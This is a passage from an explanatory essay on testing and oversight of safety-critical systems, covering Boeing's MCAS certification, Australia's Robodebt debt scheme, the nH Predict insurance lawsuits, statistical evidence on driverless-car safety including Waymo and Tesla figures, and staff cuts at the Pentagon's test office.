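The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, also appear to have cut the power, but the plane was already so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column. Shortly before the crash they apparently switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The three crews all reacted differently, and none of them reacted as Boeing had assumed.

### Simulator training, the clock and testing

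Boeing marketed the MAX by promising that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to it without simulator training, which saves airlines money. In December 2011 it agreed to cut the price for Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on another 191 aircraft, so the requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million on sales to Southwest alone. Teal called avoiding simulator training a "design objective".

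Several decisions followed from Boeing's goal of avoiding simulator training. In 2013 managers rejected a computed airspeed indicator, which Boeing 787 pilots could use to check the measured speed, because of its cost and because they feared it would lead to simulator training. That June, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". On 30 March 2016, hours after the programme's leaders approved the MCAS redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. It is unclear whether Boeing coordinated the approval and the request. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally accepted computer-based training that it expected to take about two hours.

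Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the committee in September 2020 that its employees had repeatedly described MCAS, by name and as a new system, to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers. The committee accepts that regulators knew of the system but argues that Boeing played down its importance. The FAA could have known that MCAS existed without knowing about its greater power or the ten-second response.

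The effect of schedule pressure is harder to trace. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room for two milestones, the first time the aircraft was powered up and its first flight. The head of the programme called it an "excitement generator" and said it also reminded staff of the schedule. After the first flight, Boeing rewarded Teal with restricted stock options for keeping to that schedule. In 2012, to save money, Boeing cut 2,000 hours of regression testing (rerunning tests to check that changes have not broken anything) on the aircraft's electronics. It also considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight test support and 8,000 hours in an engineering simulator. The clock and the cuts show what managers valued, but they don't establish that more time or testing would have exposed the flaw in MCAS, since Boeing did not act on the ten-second result it already had.

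The link is clearer for the alert that was supposed to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing tested the software in July 2015 and missed that the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, so it did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing noticed the problem in August 2017 but planned to delay the fix until it introduced a larger model in 2020. It told airlines and the FAA only after the Lion Air crash.

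### Delegated approval

The FAA has too few specialists to check every part of an airliner, and many of the people who best understand a design work for its maker. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, established in 2005, the agency lets companies do some certification work on its behalf. Selected Boeing employees, then known as authorised representatives, checked Boeing's designs against FAA requirements and were supposed to act for the FAA when they did so. Other countries' aviation authorities also delegate. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, so flying can be very safe under delegation.

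The FAA intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk work so that its engineers could concentrate on new or critical designs. A hazard whose risk is underrated may therefore get both too little redundancy and too little outside scrutiny. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA began its own first detailed analysis of MCAS in January 2019, after the first crash.

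At least four authorised representatives knew about the ten-second result but did not report it to the FAA, and no rule required them to. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the representatives who responded had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Returning the work to the FAA would not necessarily have removed the pressure, because the agency's managers sometimes overruled their own experts. At least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, opposed a MAX design that left the rudder cable exposed to fragments from an exploding engine, and the FAA certified it anyway. Boeing also built about 40 sets of 787 wings without a copper foil that protected the fuel tanks from lightning, before asking the FAA to approve the change. FAA specialists rejected the change on 22 February 2019, and managers reversed the decision a week later. An FAA employee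 complained that the agency was leaving the safety assessment to Boeing because it could not keep up with the delivery schedule.

### The FAA's estimate and the meaning of compliance

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and said it lacked the data to justify grounding them.

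Even when the estimated number of crashes over a fleet's lifetime is high, the risk over a few months can look tolerable. As a rough illustration, suppose the 15 crashes were spread evenly over 30 years and 3,600 aircraft, about the number airlines had ordered when the FAA certified the MAX. With around 250 aircraft in service, the chance of a crash in the next five months would be less than 2%. The second crash came within that time, so the estimate was probably too optimistic, even though it now reads as a damning warning.

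Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. A draft FAA review from February 2019 found no violations in the certification of MCAS, although it noted some of the assumptions about pilots. One exception was the sensor alert, which the acting head of the FAA said had to work on every aircraft because it was part of the approved design. The House committee concluded that if a compliant aircraft type can crash twice in five months, the regulatory system is broken.

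Boeing complied by demonstrating what the rules required, using assumptions that the rules allowed. The rules did not require anyone to test how pilots would react with all the alarms going off, or to report a test that went badly. They limited how often a failure could happen but left Boeing free to choose how to meet those limits, so prescriptive rules were not the main problem. The calculation began with a severity rating that depended on pilots reacting quickly. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that a fault could trigger, and to develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots.

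### Reforms and delegation in 2026

Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stop activating repeatedly, and in January 2020 it recommended simulator training after all. By then it estimated the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion, almost 50 times the most it could have owed Southwest. Such a large financial loss suggests that Boeing badly underestimated the risk rather than calculating it correctly and accepting it.

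In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including the failure modes of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates approval of that feature. The law also forbids companies to interfere with employees who do work the FAA has delegated. These provisions directly address the unreported simulator result and the pressure on representatives, but they depend on someone recognising that a feature is critical.

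Boeing also had production problems. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In August 2023, according to a Senate Commerce Committee document, FAA oversight officials asked their superiors to let Boeing resume issuing them. Five months later, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because four bolts were missing. The head of the FAA at the time admitted that earlier oversight had been "too lenient" (Aviación al Día, *FAA extends program allowing Boeing to perform certain tasks*, 2025).

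The FAA nevertheless renewed Boeing's general authority to do delegated work for three years from June 2025. In September it let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again, with Boeing and the agency issuing them in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) says that eight months of data showed comparable production quality whichever issued the certificates, and on 20 July 2026 it returned the task to Boeing for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) calls Boeing's progress on factory quality crucial to its plans to raise production. The FAA has also widened the industry-wide delegation programme to include some certification of flight personnel, according to the NBAA (2025), a business aviation association.

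The alternating weeks were a sensible test of whether Boeing can be trusted to check finished aircraft. But an airworthiness certificate, the last step in production, confirms that an individual aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to operate. MCAS was part of the approved design, so a MAX built exactly to that design would have had the same flaw.

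## Automated decisions adopted to save money in welfare and insurance

Some organizations adopt automated systems to save money. A welfare agency may use one to find people it has overpaid, and a health insurer may use one to estimate how long a patient will need nursing care. If the system is wrong, someone may get a bill for money they never owed or lose care they still need. These errors are harder to notice than a plane crash, because each arrives in an ordinary letter that the recipient may assume is correct. They can also look like success, because the agency records a saving when someone pays a wrongful debt, whereas the MCAS failures cost Boeing billions.

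### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a debt recovery scheme that became known as Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, later made 57 recommendations in its *Report* (2023). The scheme aimed to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to a summary by the country's financial regulator, APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). In the 2015 federal budget, the government expected it to save more than A$1 billion. In the inquiry's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes described a rushed launch and public servants who went to great lengths to "oblige ministers on a quest for savings".

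Before Robodebt, the department already compared the income people reported with tax office records. A mismatch was a reason for an officer to investigate, if necessary by getting payslips from the employer. Doing this for hundreds of thousands of people would have taken far more staff. Under Robodebt, the department wrote to the person and left them to explain the difference, sometimes with five-year-old payslips. If they did not reply or could not find the payslips, the system spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from that.

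Suppose a woman is unemployed from July to December and claims benefit for 13 fortnights. In January she starts a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. By the end of the financial year in June she has earned A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights. Under simplified benefit rules, she can receive A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

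| July to December | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Benefit paid | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

She reported her income correctly and owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt of A$5,850. The method would give the right answer for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. But many people on unemployment benefit find or lose work during the year, so the department was using it on people for whom it was especially likely to be wrong.

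The program used simple arithmetic rather than AI, so a law that covers only AI, such as the EU's AI Act, would probably not have applied to it. It would have passed verification, because it divided by 26 as its specification required, but it would have failed validation.

### The legal advice and the outcome

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, sought legal advice on the proposal before the scheme began. In November 2014 it learned that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, an Australian legal journal. The inquiry found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on to Human Services at the time.

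Officials also misled the people who were supposed to scrutinise the scheme. Australia's anti-corruption commission, the NACC (2026), investigated six people referred by the inquiry and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One, Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials during the preparation of a Cabinet submission in 2015 (Information Age, *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*). The other, Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during an investigation in 2017 (Kate Chaney, *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026). Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation of automated government decisions in March 2026.

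By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, but the government kept it going for almost three more years. The scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Bill Shorten, a minister in the next government, spoke of A$1.76 billion in alleged debts against about 526,000 people (*Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*). His figures are presumably higher because they include unpaid debts.

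Australia's Federal Court ruled the Robodebt scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. In June 2026 a judge approved another A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, and reports some people went without food or died by suicide as a result of the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme wrote of "the unreality of its projected savings".

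### Predicting how much care to cover

In the United States, patients are suing insurers over a program called nH Predict. The insurers sell Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the public health insurance for older and some disabled people. These plans cover medically necessary care in a nursing facility after a hospital stay. The insurer decides whether to pay before the patient enters the facility, and whether to keep paying during the stay. The program compares the patient with similar past patients and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay in the facility. The program comes from naviHealth, which a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought in 2020.

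The main lawsuit is named after Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Potter is a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry.

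The patients allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and threatened to dismiss employees who departed from it. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota summarises their other claims. They say the company knew the program was inaccurate, because over 90% of denials were reversed on appeal. They also say it sent a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that neared the end of the appeals process so that no case could go to court. Potter adds that naviHealth's internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. That target would leave staff little room to depart from the predictions, at least on average across their patients.

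UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning tool that helps staff arrange home care or safety equipment in time for a patient's discharge. About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals) can approve care but cannot deny it. Only doctors can deny it. naviHealth has about 122 of them, and the company says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The company also points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs, and that the government expects plans to cut medically unnecessary care.

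Both accounts could be partly right. UnitedHealth Group acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies for care. Even if a doctor makes every denial, the prediction may influence when the doctor considers one. If coordinators are also under pressure to match the predicted length of stay, they may refer more patients for possible denial.

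No court has yet decided who is right. In February 2025 the judge let the patients pursue two claims, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, because the policy documents had promised that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. Federal law overrode the other claims. The judge had to treat the patients' allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling does not confirm them.

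The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, postponed deciding whether nH Predict determines coverage. It cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That is consistent with the patients' account, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, and the increase does not show how many denials were wrong. The court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the program's purpose, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and coordinators' pay and discipline, but not the program's data, rules or source code. The trial may therefore show how staff used the predictions but not how accurate the predictions were.

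*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to request class-action status and sets December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. A similar suit against Humana is continuing after *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, 2025) dismissed only part of it. Cigna faces a suit over a different system, which allegedly let its doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second.

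### What appeals reveal

The 90% reversal rate often quoted as nH Predict's error rate covers only denials that patients appealed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals, of which 18 succeeded. If the appeal decisions were right, 18 of those denials were wrong and 2 were right, but nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 were wrong. The true error rate could therefore be anywhere between 0.18% and 99.98%. It is probably below 90%, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal, but many of these patients are old and seriously ill, and may not appeal even when they would win.

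Appeals are more common across Medicare Advantage as a whole, though still rare. According to figures Potter cites, plans denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. Appeals therefore reversed over 300,000 denials, while about 2.8 million went unchallenged.

Even successful appeals may not change the system. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that an appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging while Robodebt was running. Those decisions came from the tribunal's first tier, which did not publish them, and each settled only one person's debt. The department accepted its losses instead of appealing to the second tier, whose decisions were public. The patients suing UnitedHealth similarly allege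 that it paid late-stage claims to avoid a final ruling.

An appeal can protect people only if they know how the agency or insurer reached its decision. In the Humana case, patients allege that staff refused to show them their nH Predict reports. People also need protection while they wait for the outcome of an appeal. A welfare agency can pause debt collection, and an insurer can keep paying for care, although some of that care will turn out to be unnecessary. If a tribunal rejects the method itself, the agency should reopen every case it decided the same way.

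### Checks before and during use

Before an agency uses a system, an algorithmic impact assessment examines whom the system could harm, how badly, and whether its use is legal. It does for people's rights and finances roughly what hazard analysis does for physical safety. Canada's federal government requires departments to complete one before they automate decisions about the public. The department answers a questionnaire, and its answers determine which of four impact levels applies to the system. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The rules also cover systems that use no machine learning, so they would have applied to a scheme like Robodebt.

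There is little evidence that these assessments change decisions. Researchers would need to know which projects a department altered or abandoned because of an assessment, but the published assessments mostly concern systems that went ahead. In Robodebt, the legal advice of November 2014 answered one of the main questions in any impact assessment but did not stop the scheme. An assessment is more likely to matter if a project cannot get funding or start until someone outside the project accepts the answers. The UnitedHealth case may provide more evidence, because the court ordered the company to produce documents about its internal AI Review Board's oversight of nH Predict.

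Testing on real cases depends less on what officials choose to disclose. Human Services could have run the averaging on a few hundred old files for which officers had already obtained payslips, then compared the results with the payslips. The error in the example above would have been obvious. For nH Predict, independent doctors could review a random sample of denials without seeing the prediction. The sample would need to include patients who never appealed, because appeal figures cannot show how often the insurer was wrong about them. Reviewers should also count wrongful denials separately from wrongful approvals, since an average could hide that most of a system's errors save money.

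These tests should continue after launch, with conditions agreed in advance for suspending the system. For example, the agency might stop sending automated debt notices if more than 2% of a monthly random sample were wrong, or as soon as a tribunal found the method unlawful. The tribunal condition could have stopped Robodebt years earlier. The people who apply these conditions should not be responsible for meeting the savings target. Suspension delays the recovery of real overpayments, because officers work more slowly by hand, but the agency can usually still collect them a few months later. The harm a false debt does to the person who receives it is harder to repair, because a refund years later cannot undo it.

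## Test evidence: how much is enough and who checks it

Robodebt's income averaging was wrong so often that a small test would have exposed it. Rare failures take far more testing to find. Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for each road death, so a driverless car could be several times as deadly as a human driver and still complete a million test miles without killing anyone.

### The rule of three

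Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00, to two decimal places. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

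**p ≈ 3/n**

If the triage software from the earlier example ranked 300 critically ill patients without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 critically ill patients ranked without a mistake. The hospital in the example sees 800 a year, so the test would last almost four years.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars, using the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. The cars would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Google's test fleet had 55 vehicles at the time, and even 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

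The latest US death rate gives a similar result. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, estimates 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, 2026). The test gets longer as human drivers become safer, so this rate raises the requirement to 294 million miles. However, deaths per mile usually rise in the second half of the year. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) puts the rate for all of 2025 at 1.10, which would mean 272 million miles. The National Safety Council, a non-profit group, has a higher estimate of 1.12 for the first half of 2026 (*Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, 2026), which would mean 267 million miles.

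A safe fleet can also fail the test through bad luck. At the 1.02 rate, one death raises the required distance from 294 million miles to 465 million, and a second raises it to 617 million. A fleet with a death rate 80% below the human one would still have a 45% chance of at least one death in its first 294 million miles. Smaller safety advantages take far more miles to prove. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that it is safer.

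Testers can shorten the required distance by accepting less confidence. Carmakers sometimes use a 50% confidence level for components, which here would reduce the distance from 275 million miles to 64 million. A company under schedule pressure could use this lower level and still advertise its cars as "no deadlier than human drivers".

The rule also assumes that the test miles resemble the miles the cars will drive in service. If a fault appears only in heavy snow, 300 million test miles in Phoenix will never trigger it, and every car in the fleet will have the fault because they all run the same software.

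### What an update does to old miles

The calculation treats every mile as a trial of the same system. Suppose a fleet drives 294 million miles without a death and then gets new software. Nearly all the old miles still count if the update changed only the passengers' screen, but they count for much less if the company retrained the network that detects pedestrians, since retraining can break behaviour that used to work.

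Engineers can allow for an update by giving each mile driven before it only part of the weight of a mile driven after it. At half weight, the 294 million miles count as 147 million, and the upper bound doubles to 2.04 deaths per 100 million miles. Engineers have to judge the right weight from what changed, because they can't calculate it from the mileage. The people making that judgement often want to release the update.

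Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has far more driverless mileage than Google's fleet had in 2016. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), an insurance paper, puts its total at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025. Waymo reported 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. Even at that pace, the whole fleet would have to run one unchanged version of the software for about 18 months to reach 294 million miles without a death.

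Waymo therefore pools the miles from all its releases. It argues that splitting them would leave too little data, and that researchers commonly pool data from several manufacturers when they study automatic emergency braking. Pooling is a sensible way to tell whether the service as a whole has had fewer crashes than human drivers would have had, but a poor way to detect one bad release. If a release doubled the rate of injury crashes for 10 million miles, Waymo's overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.69 per million miles. Waymo says it assesses each release separately before deploying it.

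### Lesser crashes, simulation and prior knowledge

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths on US roads, so they provide evidence much sooner. Kalra and Paddock found that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars match the human rate of reported injuries. But injuries may not be a reliable proxy for deaths, because driverless cars have different kinds of crashes and so may have a different ratio of injuries to deaths. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human crashes reported to the police. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large among driverless crashes as among human ones, depending on which minor incidents Jang excluded. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path were also under-represented. A fleet with far fewer injuries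 than human drivers could therefore reduce deaths by a smaller or larger proportion.

Simulation can produce dangerous situations on demand and repeat them after every update. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about mistakes that people make, such as speeding or driving drunk, but weaker evidence about mistakes that only software would make, because those do not appear in records of human crashes. Simulated pedestrians may also move differently from real ones.

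It is easier to show in simulation that a system is unsafe than that it is safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It had 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. They also found unsafe situations that nobody had known about. A few thousand miles of testing are enough to reject a system that crashes this often. If a system passes, its remaining failures are probably rare and may involve situations that the simulator leaves out.

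Engineers can combine all this with road miles by using Bayes' rule, which updates an earlier degree of belief in light of new evidence. Suppose they consider only two possibilities, that a car causes half as many deaths per mile as human drivers or twice as many. Based on simulations and earlier versions, they think the first is 80% likely. After 100 million miles without a death, that probability rises to 95%, in about a third of the distance that the rule of three requires. If they had started at 50%, the same miles would have raised it only to 82%. The reduction in miles depends on the initial 80%, which is easy to inflate when a launch date is near, so a reviewer should ask for the evidence behind it.

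Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain whatever methods developers used. They recommended limited pilot programmes and rules that change as evidence comes in. The best evidence on driverless cars has come from services already carrying passengers.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

The newest comparisons come from Waymo and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same counties, using police records for passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary within a city. It counts every crash that meets its criteria, regardless of fault.

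*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the IIHS, covers driverless-car incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. The main difficulty was that companies had to report almost any contact with a driverless car to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report minor damage. The researchers read the companies' descriptions of the incidents and judged that a reasonable person would definitely or possibly have reported only 22% of them to the police, disregarding the cars' costly sensors and company branding.

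IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* compares 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with a human record of 222 billion miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

| Type of crash | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
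|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable (IIHS) | 50 million | 64 | 203 | 68% | 60–76% |
| Any injury (Waymo) | 271 million | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Any airbag deployed (Waymo) | 271 million | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 271 million | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals are simple calculations from the number of Waymo crashes, with the human rate taken as exact. This makes little statistical difference because human drivers cover so many miles. A bigger concern is that the intervals do not account for a poor match between the two groups.

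San Francisco shows how much the choice of benchmark can matter. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers there, while IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The two figures count different kinds of crashes, but IIHS also used the average for the whole urban area, whereas Waymo gave extra weight to the districts it serves. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own crash rate is slightly higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, yet its reported reduction is much larger. Waymo's weighting is reasonable because dense districts have more crashes, but much of the result depends on it. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, based on very few crashes.

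Waymo also raises the injury crash figures for human drivers because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%.

Another problem is that many driverless cars are empty when they crash, so they have no passengers who could be hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of comparable human ones. When Jang looked only at driverless cars with passengers, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag crashes have fallen as much as its injury crashes. This is a good defense of its overall record, but empty cars could still have some effect on the injury figures.

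There is strong evidence that Waymo's service has had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on similar streets. Even if Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes were twice as high as it should be, the reduction would still be 64%. The evidence does not cover freeways, snow or deaths. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison.

Only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate, so the evidence on rates does not cover other companies. Teoh and colleagues had to take that mileage from Waymo. Jang avoided the need for mileage by studying what kinds of crashes occur instead of how often. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind (95% interval 5 to 23). For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

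The companies also write the crash descriptions. Jang had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classify the descriptions, and checked its answers against separate data on which parts of the vehicles had touched. In 26 crashes the contact data showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model recognised only 7 of them. Jang blames the companies' wording, which influenced the model even though Jang had instructed it to rely on the points of contact. The rear-end ratio therefore uses the contact data. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions themselves, so the wording may have influenced them too. They say this method cannot keep up as the number of incidents grows.

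### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla's finance chief reportedly called a car using it "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and chief executive Elon Musk used a chart to claim 85% fewer crashes. In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these claims. Their letter draws on a Reuters investigation published in May (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

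The senators make four main criticisms of Tesla's method:

- Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with US crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of which are milder. Federal figures for airbag crashes were available.
- It compared its cars with all vehicles on US roads, which are older on average and have fewer safety features.
- It counted a crash only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds. The federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds.
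- It relied on data sent automatically by its cars, which may never arrive if a severe crash destroys the equipment.

The letter contains no response from Tesla, so it presents only the critics' side. In its safety report, which the senators cite, Tesla acknowledges that poor mobile coverage or damaged equipment can prevent it from recording some events. Tesla also warns drivers that they must supervise the system.

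These problems could explain much, but not all, of a tenfold advantage in Tesla's figures. If two in five tow-away crashes set off an airbag, a Tesla exactly as safe as the average car would appear 2.5 times as safe. The age of the cars probably matters less. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* describes an insurance study in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than people driving newer cars, which implies that the newer cars had about 20% fewer claims than average. Correcting for both problems would reduce a tenfold advantage to roughly threefold.

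The choice of time window could matter more, but nobody outside Tesla can tell how much. If the car drifts towards a barrier and the driver takes control eight seconds before hitting it, Tesla's method leaves the crash out. A 30-second window would include that crash, but it would also include crashes that the driver caused after taking control. Tesla could publish results for both windows.

Supervised miles test the software and the driver together, so even better statistics would not show how safely the software drives on its own. The driver decides when to switch the system on and when to intervene. If drivers prevented a crash every 10,000 miles, the system would have an excellent crash record but be far too dangerous to use unsupervised. To judge how safe it is without a driver, a reviewer would need to know how often drivers intervened and what would have happened if they had not.

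NHTSA does not require companies to report how far their cars drive, and it describes its crash reports as an early warning of defects, not a basis for comparing companies. The senators want the agency to demand mileage, road types and the method behind any public safety claim. They also say Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds details of its crashes as confidential business information. Waymo has an interest in favourable results too, but it lets outsiders download its mileage and the list of crashes behind its figures, so they can recalculate the results with a different benchmark.

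### The Pentagon's test office

In 1983, Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to check the US military's own weapons testing. Operational tests examine whether a weapon works in realistic conditions when operated by the troops who will use it. The director's office oversees these tests and reports the results to Congress. It is part of the Department of Defense but separate from the programmes that deliver the weapons.

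On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any work that was redundant or not required by law. He argued that such work slowed the delivery of the best systems to the troops and estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

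The department's AI strategy of January 2026 takes a similar position. It ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not quite do what their makers and users intend. It also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law.

Delay can lead to deaths in a war, as it can in a hospital. A system that stops half of the enemy's drones today may save more soldiers than one that stops 90% in three years, but only if it does stop half and not a tenth. Operational tests measure that rate. The risk of waiting and the risk of fielding a weapon after too little testing have to be compared for each weapon, because either could be larger.

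The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the cuts in *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026). It counted 126 civilian positions at the office before the cuts, of which 106 were filled, and 30 afterward. The office therefore lost about 76 civilian employees, or more than 70% of those it had. Breaking Defense puts the loss at nearly 100 civilian posts, but some of those were vacant.

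The office also reduced its workload by removing 90 of the 173 weapons programmes on its 2025 oversight list. Some had been cancelled or merged, and the office decided that some no longer needed oversight. If it added no programmes, the remaining 83 amount to 2.8 per civilian employee, up from 1.6 before the cuts. This ratio is rough because the employee count includes administrative staff and excludes military personnel and contractors.

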